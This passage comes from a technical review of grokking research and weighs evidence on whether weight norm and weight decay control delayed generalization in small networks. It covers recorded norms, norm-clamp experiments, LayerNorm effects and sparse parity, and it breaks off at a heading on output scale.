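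The norm also rises with weak weight decay. At λ = 0.0001 it ends at about 13, and generalization still comes late. Truong and colleagues' theorem that the norm must fall therefore does not apply to every model. Their proof assumes that the gradient vanishes once the network has memorized its data, but in this model the gradient does not vanish.

Boursier and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, grokking in regression requires weight decay. Gning and Dohmatob's result appears to contradict this, since they train their model with a regression loss, but they judge training success by accuracy, at a point where a tenth of the training loss remains. If the training loss had reached zero, the gradient would be zero too, and plain gradient descent without weight decay would stop changing the weights.

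Noise in training can cause delayed generalization even without weight decay. Lyu and colleagues cite a proof of this for the two-layer network with coefficients u_k² − v_k², trained on labels that receive fresh random noise at every step. With learning rate η, the network fits the data in roughly 1/η steps. The noise then gradually pushes the weights toward flatter parts of the set of solutions, so the network generalizes after roughly 1/η² steps.

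### Assumptions about the gradient and the task

These results conflict largely because the models make different assumptions about the gradient after memorization. If the gradient vanishes and training has no noise, only decay still changes the weights, and the delay must scale as 1/(ηλ). If part of the training loss remains, as in Gning and Dohmatob's model, the gradient can lead to generalization with or without decay, on a timescale that decay does not set. The MNIST experiment of Liu and colleagues is closer to the first case, because a network with about 200,000 weights can fit 1,000 images almost exactly under squared error. Modular addition with cross-entropy lies between the two. Its gradient becomes very small but, apart from rounding, never reaches zero, so decay can dominate at λ = 1 and matter much less at very small λ.

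The models also differ in whether a small norm is enough to represent the true rule. A multiplication table needs only one pattern, so a falling norm leads toward the true rule. A rule that depends slightly on many inputs, or strongly on one faint input, can require a larger norm than a wrong rule that fits the same data, and then weight decay works against generalization. None of the theorems shows whether the true rule has the smaller norm for a transformer learning modular addition by gradient descent. The λ sweep by Truong and colleagues suggests that it does, since the norm fell by more than half between memorization and generalization at every λ from 0.1 to 1.

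## Weight norms recorded while networks generalize

Researchers can record the weight norm during training to see how it behaves in real networks, which the proofs do not establish. If the weight norm explanation is right, the norm should be high when a network has memorized its data, then fall toward w_c before test accuracy rises. Many recorded runs follow this pattern, but in others the norm keeps rising and the network still generalizes late.

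### Norms that fall

Liu and colleagues recorded the weight norm of a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. The norm rose at first, peaked while the network fitted only its training pairs, and dropped below its starting value as the network generalized. The early rise fits their view that memorizing takes the network past w_c even from ordinary starting weights. But cross-entropy would produce a rise anyway, because a network that already classifies every training pair correctly can lower the loss further by increasing its weights, which enlarges its outputs. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* describes the same trade-off, in which the loss first falls while the norm grows, and later both fall together.

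Nanda and colleagues compared the timing of the fall in weight norm with the growth of the rotation mechanism in the same kind of transformer. At each stage of training, they measured the loss using only the part of the output built from the frequencies that the final network uses. The network had memorized its training pairs by step 1,400. Over the next 8,000 steps, the mechanism developed and the norm fell smoothly, while the test loss on the full output stayed flat. Between steps 9,400 and 14,000, the norm fell sharply and the test loss dropped with it.

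Nanda and colleagues infer from the smooth fall that weight decay probably drives the mechanism's formation. The sharp fall is harder to treat as a cause, because by then the mechanism could already do the task and the network was losing memorized answers that were no longer needed. Weight decay can shrink the weights further once the network has a solution that works with smaller weights, so the sharp fall may be a result of finding that solution.

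Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, plotted weight norm and accuracy for MNIST and modular addition and found that the norm usually began to fall before test accuracy rose. They conclude that a falling norm is sufficient for grokking but not necessary, and they support sufficiency with a theorem. The theorem guarantees a correct answer on any test example close enough to a training example, and the allowed distance grows as the product of the squared norm and the sharpness of the loss shrinks.

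The theorem guarantees nothing about held-out pairs in modular addition with one-hot inputs, however small the norm. It requires a distance of at most 1, but two different pairs are at least √2 apart, because changing one number switches off one entry and switches on another. Tan and Huang also reproduce the sudden jump in accuracy, but only after choosing four constants and assuming a particular distribution of distances. The order of events in their plots is better evidence than the theorem, but it fits either direction of causation, since Nanda and colleagues found the mechanism forming during the same early fall.

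### Similar norms after very different delays

If a threshold norm controls generalization, different networks should generalize at similar norms. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* reports such a result for addition modulo 97, with 20% of the table used for training. It gives the root-mean-square weight, which is the norm divided by the square root of the number of weights. Five networks of width 512 had an average value of 0.0219 when they generalized, with a standard deviation of 14.5% of the average. A sixth network, of width 256, generalized at 0.0695. Each result comes from a single random seed.

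The agreement depends on the choice of measure. The layer sizes determine the number of weights, about 1.15 million in the four-layer networks and 3.25 million in the transformer, so the ordinary weight norm can be calculated from the published figures. The last column below shows how long weight decay alone would take to reduce the norm from its starting value. The times for the networks trained with SGD are based on the assumption that decay is part of the gradient, so that their momentum of 0.9 amplifies it tenfold.

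| Network | λ | Root-mean-square weight | Weight norm | Delay in steps | Steps with decay alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, GELU, width 256 | 0.002 | 0.0695 | 30 | 32,000 | 8,400 |
| Four layers, GELU | 0.0005 | 0.0236 | 25 | 54,000 | 14,500 |
| Four layers, GELU | 0.001 | 0.0225 | 24 | 26,000 | 7,400 |
| Four layers, ReLU | 0.0005 | 0.0219 | 23 | 180,000 | 15,000 |
| Transformer | 1 | 0.0254 | 46 | 58,000 | 1,600 |
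| Transformer | 5 | 0.0160 | 29 | 12,000 | 400 |

The transformer with λ = 1 stands out when the networks are compared by ordinary norm, and the narrow network no longer does. The same transformer, trained at two settings of λ, has both the highest and the lowest root-mean-square values among the five wide networks. Truong and colleagues also found that norms at generalization were tightly concentrated, and they saw the same shift toward smaller norms at stronger weight decay.

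The comparison between activation functions is also less dramatic than it first looks. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and the study reports that the ReLU network took 6.9 times as long as the GELU network to generalize at almost the same norm. But that comparison sets a ReLU network with λ = 0.0005 against a GELU network with twice the decay. With equal decay the delays were 180,000 and 54,000 steps, a ratio of 3.3. (The average over five seeds at these settings gives 4.3.)

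A real difference remains, which the study attributes to GELU letting the norm reach the threshold sooner. The last column suggests another possibility, because decay alone would have brought either network to its final norm in about 15,000 steps. The study also describes a rapid early fall toward a low plateau. If a network spends most of its delay near that plateau, its norm at generalization mainly reflects where decay and the gradient balance. Two networks could then have the same norm for tens of thousands of steps while only one generalizes.

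Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, tracked the weight norm in 20 networks with two hidden layers, trained with AdamW on addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. In all 14 networks that showed a real delay between memorization and generalization, the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization, with a median ratio of 0.42. Kataria conjectures that generalization begins when the ratio crosses a threshold between 0.3 and 0.5. A quarter of the ratios were above 0.54, so any common threshold must be loose.

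The norm at memorization did not predict when these networks generalized, with a rank correlation of 0.06. This is consistent with the shrinkage formula, ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηλ), which predicts a weak correlation here. The product of learning rate and weight decay, ηλ, varies by a factor of up to 900 across Kataria's settings, while the logarithm of the norm ratio varies only about twofold over the middle half of the runs. The variation in ηλ would obscure any effect of the norm, particularly with 14 runs.

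Kataria also found that networks whose norm fell faster generalized sooner. If the rate was measured from memorization to generalization, this correlation would be almost automatic, because the same drop in norm over a shorter delay gives a higher rate.

A larger comparison by Kataria tests the formula better. It covered networks trained at 384 combinations of width, training share, learning rate η and weight decay λ, of which 297 generalized. Among those, the time to generalize was proportional to λ^−0.64 and η^−0.50, whereas pure shrinkage predicts an exponent of −1 for both. Increasing weight decay tenfold shortened this time by a factor of about 4.4 instead of 10, and doubling the training share shortened it by a factor of about four. The fit covers the whole time from the start of training, and some networks trained on 97% of the table, where there is little delay to shorten. Both weaken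 the measured effect of λ, so the exponents are evidence against shrinkage as the complete explanation but do not show how much it contributes.

### Norms that rise without weight decay

Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on addition modulo 23, using squared error, plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The test loss fell long after the training loss, and the weight norm increased during training. They found the same pattern with other moduli between 13 and 31, and on a task in which a network had to learn the square of one hidden combination of its inputs.

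The test was easier than in most grokking experiments because the network trained on 90% of the 529 pairs. Most held-out pairs had their mirror image in the training set, so a network that had learned only that a + b equals b + a could answer about 86% of the 53 held-out pairs. The late improvement is therefore less comparable to learning modular addition from a third of the table, but the easier test doesn't explain the norm. Squared error doesn't explain it either, and it strengthens the counterexample because the network could not have gained from inflating its outputs.

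*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* reports that without weight decay, networks trained with cross-entropy on enough modular addition pairs began to generalize, then stopped when rounding errors removed the gradient. They got further with more precise arithmetic, but with 40% of the pairs modulo 113, test accuracy stayed at chance even in 64-bit arithmetic. When the paper's StableMax function replaced softmax, the networks grokked without weight decay while their norms grew substantially.

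StableMax replaces the exponential eˣ in softmax with x + 1 for positive outputs and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. If the correct answer has an output of 30 and the other 112 answers have outputs of 0, softmax gives the correct answer a probability within about 10⁻¹¹ of 1, while StableMax gives it about 22%. So besides preventing rounding errors, StableMax leaves a much larger loss than softmax would, and a much stronger gradient. Lyu and colleagues' network improved slowly under ordinary cross-entropy with λ = 0, so the stronger gradient may matter as much as preventing rounding errors.

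A rising norm also does not show that the generalizing solution needs a larger norm to produce outputs of the same size. Suppose the norm of a three-layer homogeneous network doubles while its outputs become 16 times larger. Doubling the weights alone would make the outputs only eight times larger, so a change in the direction of the weights must account for the remaining factor of two. Scaling the weights down until the outputs returned to their original size would reduce the norm to 2/16^(1/3), or about 0.79, times its original value.

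Growth in the raw norm contradicts the explanation that a network must move inward to a favourable shell. It does not necessarily contradict the other norm-based explanation, from Varma and colleagues, who compare the norms that two mechanisms need to produce outputs of the same size. The squared-error runs of Kumar and colleagues are harder for both explanations to account for, because the targets in those runs fix the size of the outputs.

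The most direct evidence that generalization doesn't require the weight norm to fall comes from a change to the optimizer. After memorization, most of the gradient under cross-entropy points along the weights and only enlarges the outputs. "Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" introduces a method that keeps only the part of each gradient at right angles to the weights. With plain gradient descent, such a step can never shorten the weight vector. For example, a step of length 0.1 from a norm of 3 gives a norm of √9.01, slightly more than 3. Although its norm could only grow, a transformer trained this way on subtraction reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without weight decay and without first overfitting.

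The transformers that generalized without weight decay in *When Data Falls Short* also had growing norms, but they were trained partly to match the output probabilities of a teacher, another transformer that had already grokked the same operation for a different modulus. Transformers trained on the data alone, without weight decay and with 30% of the pairs, did not generalize within 15,000 steps.

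The students show that a good solution can have a large and growing norm. They are weak evidence about how a network finds such a solution without a teacher, because a teacher's outputs can contain information about the rule that is missing from the training labels. In the runs without a teacher, weight decay determined whether networks grokked, since those trained with it on the same 30% did.

### Rewarding large weights on MNIST

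Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, used the MNIST setup of Liu and colleagues to train a three-layer network on 1,000 images, with α = 8, η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01. The network's weight norm fell as it generalized. Golechha then subtracted δ times the sum of the squared weights from the loss, so that larger weights lowered the loss. By manual search, Golechha found that at δ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ the network generalized after a delay while its norm kept increasing.

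So small a reward can matter because Adam adds only a tiny constant, 10⁻⁸ by default, to the typical gradient size by which it divides each step. When the gradient of the training loss has become negligible, the reward contributes an outward step of

η × 2δθ/10⁻⁸ = 0.04ηθ

for a weight θ. Ordinary decay contributes an inward step of 0.01ηθ. The network then behaves as if its weight decay were −0.03, and its norm grows by about 3% every 1,000 steps.

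Golechha concludes that the norm does not cause grokking. The run shows that a network can generalize while its total norm rises far from the supposed shell, but that total includes weights that don't affect its outputs. Some pixels at the edges of MNIST images are always black. If black enters the network as zero, the weights attached to those pixels have no effect, and the reward increases them freely. The total norm could therefore rise while the weights that affect predictions shrink.

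The experiment's loss function is also unclear, because the report gives cross-entropy in the text and squared error in the list of settings. On MNIST, the choice of loss strongly affects how large the initial weights must be to delay generalization. The result also did not hold in Golechha's run on IMDb film reviews, where the norm fell during generalization, as Liu and colleagues would expect.

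Golechha proposes three other measures of progress, including "absolute weight entropy", the sum of −|θ| log|θ| over the weights in a layer. In these MNIST runs, it tracks generalization better than the norm does, dropping sharply at generalization whether the norm rose or fell. But like the norm, it changes when all the weights grow or shrink together, because the formula uses the raw weights without first dividing them by their total.

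### Why some networks need weight decay

The runs without weight decay appear to contradict Nanda and colleagues, whose transformers did not grok without regularization. But the experiments differ in several ways.

| Experiment without weight decay | Loss | Share of pairs used for training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Cross-entropy with softmax | 30% | No grokking |
| *When Data Falls Short*, without a teacher | Cross-entropy with StableMax | 30% | No grokking in 15,000 steps |
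| *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* | Cross-entropy with StableMax | 40% | Grokking, norm rises |
| Kumar and colleagues | Squared error | 90% | Grokking, norm rises |

The loss function probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Under softmax cross-entropy, weight decay keeps the outputs small enough to preserve some gradient after memorization. Squared error and StableMax preserve more of that gradient without decay. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, the unexplained part of the training labels has the same effect. The loss function does not explain all of the disagreement, though, since squared error without regularization has failed in networks with more than one hidden layer.

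The two StableMax rows suggest that the amount of data also matters. A network memorizes a smaller training set more easily, so its outputs grow and its gradient vanishes sooner, often before test accuracy has moved at all. With a larger set, test accuracy can improve before the gradient vanishes. The two experiments also differ in architecture and length, so the extra ten percentage points of data may not be the only reason one succeeded and the other failed. A run of 15,000 steps is also short compared with the million-step run of Power and colleagues.

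That run used the Adam optimizer, so grokking without weight decay is possible with Adam, and Adam may even help. Adaptive optimizers sometimes have bursts of instability called slingshots. The StableMax researchers suggest that these bursts can stop the gradient from vanishing completely, which would explain some cases of grokking under softmax without weight decay. Kumar and colleagues used plain gradient descent, which has no such mechanism, but none is necessary with squared error.

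Differences in the definition of grokking explain less. Kumar and colleagues define it by a late fall in test loss, while most work on modular arithmetic looks for a late rise in accuracy. A late fall in loss alone can be misleading, but Kumar and colleagues also plotted accuracy for modular addition, and the same run shows grokking by that measure. The weight norm rises throughout these runs, so the final norm is higher whether one compares it with the norm at the start or at memorization.

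If grokking can occur without weight decay, we still need to explain why decay shortens the delay in many runs. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it pushes a network out of lazy training, which requires the weights to move only in certain combinations, because decay pulls every weight toward zero. Kumar and colleagues cite a proof by Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari that under weight decay a network's effective features change at a rate proportional to the decay strength λ. The delay should therefore be proportional to 1/λ, even if no particular weight norm favours generalization.

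Kumar and colleagues' account also has difficulty explaining grokking in transformers. In the set-up of Nanda and colleagues, the network leaves the lazy regime early, at about the time its norm rises steeply, but generalizes only much later. Kumar and colleagues therefore describe the change from lazy training to feature learning as sufficient but not necessary for delayed generalization.

### A cause or a by-product

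Delayed generalization does not require the total weight norm to fall. The norm rose in two counterexamples, the squared-error runs of Kumar and colleagues and the StableMax runs, which used different architectures and losses. The norm may still matter in a transformer trained with strong weight decay, where the gradient nearly vanishes and where shrinkage was a fairly good predictor of the delays that Truong and colleagues reported.

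In such a transformer, a falling norm could allow the network to generalize, either by ending lazy training or by making memorized answers too hard to maintain. Alternatively, the network could first find a solution that needs less weight, after which decay reduces the norm to what that solution requires. The two processes can also alternate, with each small fall in the norm favoring the better solution a little more. In all three cases, the norm is lower after generalization than before it, as in Kataria's 14 runs.

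The value of the norm at generalization is also hard to interpret. In a network with weight decay, the norm settles where decay balances the gradient, and that point depends on λ, the loss and the number of weights. Similar networks trained in similar ways will therefore tend to settle at similar norms, whether or not the norm controls generalization. In the transformer, the norm fell from 46 to 29 when λ rose from 1 to 5, which is expected if the norm settles at a balance point but hard to reconcile with a threshold fixed by the task and the architecture.

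Slowly reducing quantities other than the Euclidean norm can also lead to grokking. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* obtained late generalization with weak penalties on the sum of the absolute weights and on the sum of a weight matrix's singular values. Each penalty led to late generalization on problems where the kind of solution it favours generalizes. In those runs, the Euclidean norm could fall as the network generalized without being the cause.

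Changing the weight decay coefficient λ and tracking the norm cannot show which explanation is correct, because λ also changes the size of the outputs, the strength of the gradient and how fast features change. Under every explanation considered so far, stronger decay would usually make the norm fall faster and test accuracy rise earlier.

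## Experiments that hold the weight norm fixed

Some researchers have set the norm directly during training instead of changing it through weight decay. Liu and colleagues did this with their one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. They multiplied its standard starting weights by α = 0.8 and rescaled the weights after every step to keep the norm constant. Training and test accuracy rose almost together, whereas the same network generalized much later when trained normally.

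This result fits the weight norm explanation, because a network held at a small norm can't reach the large norms where memorization is supposed to happen. But the experiment tested only one fixed norm. It also made two changes at once, starting the network at a smaller norm and keeping the norm fixed throughout training, and either could have removed the delay.

Rescaling also cancels weight decay almost exactly. If decay shrinks every weight by 0.1%, rescaling reverses it. Generalization at a fixed norm therefore comes from the gradient changing the direction of the weight vector, without any shrinkage.

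### The norm reached in free training

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong and colleagues held the weight norm fixed at several values and compared the results. Their main network has two layers, with 256 hidden GELU units, and represents each input number as a trainable 128-dimensional embedding. They trained it on modular addition using AdamW with learning rate η = 0.001 and weight decay λ = 1, except when varying these settings.

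They first trained without fixing the norm and recorded its value when test accuracy reached 90%. For p = 59, this value stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of the table used for training rose from 30% to 65%, a variation of 1–2%. At λ = 3, a tenfold change in the learning rate changed the norm by less than 1%, although the time to generalize changed sevenfold. Weight decay and the size of the task affected the norm much more.

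| Setting varied | Values | Norm at generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay λ | 3, 1, 0.3 | 49, 55, 63 |
| Modulus p | 29, 41, 59, 79, 97 | 42, 48, 55, 61, 67 |

The norm changed by less than 2% between 80% and 95% test accuracy, so close agreement across training shares is only weak evidence for a threshold, as in the recordings of other networks.

### The clamp and its controls

Truong and colleagues then used a norm clamp. From a fixed step after memorization, they rescaled the weights after every update to keep the norm at ρ times w_c, where w_c is the norm at which the freely trained network generalized. The clamp fixed only the total norm, and each layer's share of it drifted about as much as in free training.

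Each clamped run had a control with the same starting weights, training pairs and path up to the clamp. Truong and colleagues also kept the running averages that Adam uses to scale its steps, so the clamp did not restart the optimizer. With p = 59 and 16 random seeds per setting, they found the following median times to generalize.

| Held-norm ratio ρ | Held norm | Steps at η = 0.001 | Steps at η = 0.008 |
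|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Networks generalized at every norm in the table, so they do not need to reach w_c to generalize. But the held norm had a large effect on the wait. At η = 0.001, the wait was 19 times as long at the highest norm as at the lowest, although the highest norm was only about 1.5 times the lowest. An eightfold change in the learning rate changed the wait by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

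Rescaling the weights thousands of times might itself disturb training. Truong (2026) tested this in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* by saving networks at step 800, after they had memorized their training pairs, and continuing training from each saved state in four ways. The table gives the median number of further steps to generalize, over 12 seeds.

| Treatment after step 800 | p = 59 | p = 97 |
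|---|---|---|
| Norm held at its current value divided by 1.15 | 1,525 | 1,338 |
| Norm left free | 4,225 | 1,950 |
| Norm held at its current value | 7,200 | 6,600 |
| Norm held at 1.15 times its current value | 24,162 | 21,600 |

Three of the four treatments use the same constant rescaling, so the rescaling itself can't explain why their delays differ more than fifteenfold. The delays follow the same order as the norms being held fixed.

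The two middle rows also show that keeping the norm from falling naturally made the wait for generalization 1.7 times as long for p = 59 and 3.4 times as long for p = 97. So in these networks, a falling norm makes generalization happen sooner but is not necessary for it.

### An exponential law for held norms

In a finer sweep from ρ = 0.85 to 1.25, Truong and colleagues found that the time to generalize was roughly proportional to e^(kρ), with k = 7.64. A joint fit to four moduli between 41 and 71 gave k ≈ 7.5. If T(ρ) is the time at held-norm ratio ρ, the law can be written as

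T(ρ) = T(1) × e^(k(ρ − 1)).

With k = 7.5, raising the held norm by 10% of w_c multiplies the wait by about 2.1. Starting from the measured 4,077 steps at ρ = 1, the prediction for ρ = 1.15 is

4,077 × e^(7.5 × 0.15) ≈ 12,600 steps,

which is within 7% of the measured 13,426. The same calculation for ρ = 1.30 gives about 38,700 steps, well above the measured 27,925. Some of the runs at ρ = 1.30 had not finished within their 30,000 steps, but longer runs, in which every network generalized, confirmed the shortfall. For p = 59 they took 0.71 times as long as predicted, and for p = 41 only 0.39 times.

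The law also fails at low norms. Networks learning addition modulo 31 memorized their training pairs when held at ρ = 0.85, but did not generalize within the training budget. Truong and colleagues suggest that the held norm, 34, was too small for the network to form the solution efficiently.

They interpret the shortfall at high norms as saturation, meaning that the delay eventually grows more slowly than exponentially. Truong later repeated two settings for p = 59 in 64-bit arithmetic, and the results cast doubt on this interpretation.

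| ρ | Steps in 32-bit arithmetic | Steps in 64-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 12,750 | 12,160 |
| 1.25 | 25,400 | No generalization by 60,000 |

The exponential law predicts about 26,600 steps at ρ = 1.25. The 32-bit result agrees with this only because of rounding errors, since with more precise arithmetic the delay was more than twice the prediction. The delay may grow faster than exponentially at high norms, and the apparent saturation at ρ = 1.30 may be another effect of rounding. It is unclear why rounding would speed up generalization here, since *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* found that it stalls learning. Truong's later fits stop at ρ = 1.15.

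It is also doubtful that all task sizes share one value of k. When k was fitted separately for each size, it fell steadily from 7.92 at p = 41 to 7.07 at p = 71. Truong and colleagues attribute this drift to noise because the error ranges overlap. The later paper fits the delay against the norm itself, with slopes of 0.140 for p = 59 and 0.094 for p = 97. Multiplying each slope by the corresponding w_c gives k ≈ 7.6 and k ≈ 6.2, which suggests that the decline is real.

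Even the exponential form is hard to establish over such a narrow range of norms. If the delay grew as ρ^7.5, raising ρ from 1 to 1.15 would multiply it by 2.85, compared with 3.08 under the exponential law. In the later paper, the exponential fitted clearly better than a power law at four moduli, but the two fitted almost equally well at p = 43.

### When a delay looks like prevention

Truong and colleagues concluded in an earlier report that holding the norm high prevents grokking. They had stopped training at 20,000 steps, when no network at ρ = 1.30 had generalized. By 30,000 steps, at least 12 of the 16 networks had generalized at each learning rate.

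This mistake is easy to make because the delay rises steeply. Under the fitted law, the median wait for p = 59 passes 20,000 steps at about ρ = 1.21. If an experiment stopped at 20,000 steps, most networks below this value would generalize and most above it would not, which could look like a barrier. The 64-bit run does not settle whether networks can generalize at still higher norms, because one that has not generalized by 60,000 steps may be very slow or may never succeed.

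The same caution applies to the U-shaped test loss curve of Liu and colleagues. If they stopped a large-norm run before the network generalized, the curve shows a high test loss at that norm that longer training might have lowered.

### Passing through a norm and staying there

At first sight, the exponential law contradicts the logarithmic law that Truong and colleagues derived in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*. But the logarithmic law describes a norm that is free to fall. A network that starts 30% above w_c then needs only

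ln 1.3/(ηλ) ≈ 262

extra steps at η = 0.001 and λ = 1, because it soon leaves the high norms behind. Holding it 30% above w_c adds almost 24,000 steps. The logarithmic law gives the time needed to travel from one norm to another, while the exponential law describes how slowly a network learns to generalize when it has to stay at one norm.

The runs that continued from step 800 suggest that the delay in this small network is closer to waiting at a fixed norm than to the unopposed decay assumed in the logarithmic law. The networks held at their step-800 norm needed about 8,000 steps in total for p = 59. That figure falls between the waits at ρ = 1.05 and ρ = 1.10 in Truong's other clamp runs, so the norm at step 800 was probably about 8% above w_c. Weight decay alone would close that gap in fewer than 80 steps, but the free networks took another 4,225. They evidently spent most of their delay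 near w_c, with the gradient opposing most of the decay.

### One-time changes and small starting weights

Changing the norm briefly has little effect on when a network generalizes. Truong and colleagues rescaled networks once, after memorization, to norms between 0.70 and 1.30 times w_c, then let them train freely. The median time to generalize stayed within about 15% of the control. Holding the norm fixed throughout training changed that time by a factor of 7.3 over a narrower range, from ρ = 0.90 to 1.15. After a single rescaling, the optimizer soon brings the norm back. The logarithmic law also predicts a small effect of 262 extra steps, which is about 6% of a 4,000-step wait.

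Truong and colleagues also shrank the initial weights and then trained without constraining the norm. The norm moved back toward w_c, and the network generalized no earlier than usual. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with α = 0.8, holding the norm fixed throughout training therefore probably removed the delay, and the smaller initial weights may have contributed little.

This result limits the claim that initialization scale determines grokking. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, weight decay reduces the direct contribution of the starting weights to about 2% after 4,000 steps, so their size has little reason to matter by then. Lyu and colleagues saw a strong effect of α on modular addition, but their decay per step was 5,000 times weaker, so the starting weights could influence the network for millions of steps. Mohamadi and colleagues closed the gap between training and test accuracy by shrinking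 the starting weights of another kind of network, so the null result isn't universal. With strong decay and ordinary starting weights, though, the excess norm that slows a network down comes mostly from growth during memorization.

Holding the norm below w_c also showed no benefit beyond that of stronger weight decay. Truong and colleagues trained networks without fixing the norm, using weight decay λ between 1 and 8, and plotted the time to generalize against the norm at generalization. Networks clamped at low norms fell on the same curve. Their faster generalization could therefore be an effect of stronger regularization, and Truong and colleagues do not claim it as a separate effect.

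They claim that the long delays above w_c are different, because no setting of weight decay leads to generalization at norms of 63–71. Their own results contradict this at the lower end of that range, since free networks with λ = 0.3 generalized at a norm of about 63, the same as in the clamp experiment at ρ = 1.15. The comparison curve includes no λ below 1, so it cannot show whether weak decay produces the same delay as a high clamp.

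### How LayerNorm breaks the link

Most transformers contain LayerNorm, an operation that subtracts the mean from a list of signals and divides the result by its standard deviation. The list (1, 3) becomes (−1, 1), and so does (2, 6). Doubling all the signals that enter LayerNorm therefore doesn't change what comes out, so weights that only set the overall size of those signals can grow or shrink without affecting the network's output.

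The unembedding, the last weight matrix in a transformer, comes after the final LayerNorm. It converts the normalized signals into one output per possible answer, so doubling it doubles every output. If the weight norm affects grokking because it sets the scale of the network's function, then grokking in a network with LayerNorm should depend on the norm of the unembedding rather than the total norm.

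Truong and colleagues tested this in a one-layer transformer. With LayerNorm, the total norm at generalization varied by 15–17% across training shares, while the norm of the unembedding varied by only 3–5%. This fits the prediction, but the clamping results fit it less well. Holding the unembedding above its usual norm at most doubled the delay, and clamping weights that come before a LayerNorm had a comparable effect, so no single norm controlled the delay in this network. One reason is that a transformer layer adds its output to its input, so enlarging one group of weights changes the proportions of the two, and LayerNorm does not undo that change.

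Removing LayerNorm restored the strong effect of the total norm. The freely trained transformer generalized at a norm of about 37. Clamping the norm gave these median times over 16 seeds.

| Held-norm ratio ρ | Steps to generalize |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 73,966 |
| 1.20 | 99,920 |

The first three rows give k ≈ 15, about twice the value for the two-layer network, so raising the held norm by 10% of w_c makes the wait nearly five times as long. At ρ = 1.20, the wait was again shorter than the law predicts. At ρ = 1.15, the transformer had not reached 90% accuracy within 30,000 steps, so here too a delay had looked like prevention. Truong's later transformer without LayerNorm was similarly sensitive, with k ≈ 17. Its wait rose from 1,238 steps at ρ = 1 to 16,112 at ρ = 1.15.

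*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) examines how much attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which inputs to combine, come to differ from one another after the network has generalized. In a four-layer transformer with LayerNorm, resetting two of the eight heads in each layer reduced these differences. Reducing the weight norm once, at the same point in training, had no statistically significant effect.

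Truong and colleagues cite this null result as support for their account of LayerNorm. The support is weak because a one-time change in norm also had little effect in their own network without LayerNorm, and because Verma mainly measured how the heads behaved, not the grokking delay.

Verma also found that raising the weight decay λ from 0.1 to 2 cut the time to generalize from 1,090 passes through the training data to 83. Weight decay therefore strongly affects the timing even in a network with LayerNorm, where the total norm no longer sets the scale of the outputs. It must act at least partly in some way other than by changing the scale of the outputs, for example by changing the effective learning rate, which is the size of an update relative to the weights it changes.

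### Fixing the length of the signals

Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, fixed the size of the signals inside a transformer and left the weight norm free. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total, a vector called the residual stream. Yildirim rescaled this vector to length 1 before each layer's attention and feedforward parts and again after adding their results. Yildirim also normalized the unembedding, which kept every output between −10 and 10.

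On addition modulo 113, with 30% of the table for training and η = 0.0001, ordinary transformers with LayerNorm took an average of 54,160 steps to generalize. The constrained transformers took 2,400 steps with λ = 1 and 2,480 with λ = 0, and their training and test accuracy rose together. Each average covers ten seeds.

Normalizing the unembedding alone was not enough to make the networks generalize quickly. In the experiments on modular multiplication, every network had a normalized unembedding, but those with ordinary LayerNorm still needed about 28,000 steps to reach 95% test accuracy, compared with about 2,200 for those with a fixed-length residual stream.

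Yildirim links the result to the logarithmic law, arguing that the constraint removes the difference in norm between memorizing and generalizing solutions. But that law is about the norm of the weights, which the constraint does not fix. The run with λ = 0 is harder to reconcile with a norm-based explanation, because the delay disappeared even though nothing was shrinking the weights.

The constraint helped only on some tasks. On composing rearrangements of five objects, all 20 constrained networks memorized their training examples but stayed near chance on held-out examples for 100,000 steps. Eight of the ten ordinary LayerNorm networks generalized. Yildirim's explanation is that fixed-length signals suit the circular patterns useful for modular arithmetic but not the structures needed for rearrangements.

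Yildirim also removed the delay on modular addition without fixing any length, by making attention give equal weight to every input, which builds in the fact that a + b = b + a. An intervention can eliminate grokking by making the right solution easier to find, so the success of the fixed-length network does not by itself show that the size of the signals caused the original delay.

### Sparse parity

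Modular addition has a regular solution based on rotations, and the effect of the norm might depend on that solution. Truong and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on sparse parity, where the network must find the few bits that determine the label. They used a network without embeddings or normalization layers, so the total norm again affects the scale of its outputs.

The pattern in free training largely carried over. The network grokked, and weight decay determined the norm at which it did so. A fourfold change in the learning rate changed the time to generalize about fourfold, but changed that norm by only about 3%. Unlike in modular addition, the norm at generalization changed with the amount of training data.

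The clamp results differed more between parity and modular addition. On parity, holding the norm above its natural value gave the same combinations of norm and delay as training freely with weaker decay, and holding it below matched stronger decay. Clamping therefore caused no delay beyond what weight decay could produce. Truong and colleagues suggest that parity has generalizing solutions at many norms, whereas modular addition has nearly one solution at a particular scale. They did not test this explanation, and the contrast itself is uncertain because the modular addition comparison did not include decay weak enough to reach high norms.

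These parity networks grokked, so the training set-up rather than the task must explain why the 15 earlier parity runs by Truong and colleagues showed no delay.

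## Experiments that separate the norm from its effects

In a network without normalization layers, increasing the weight norm also produces larger outputs, brings training closer to the lazy regime and makes each update smaller relative to the weights. A norm clamp alters all of these together, so it can show that the delay depends on the norm, but not whether the norm acts directly or through one of these effects. Other experiments change one of these effects while holding the norm fixed, or match the norm while varying something else.

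### Output scale

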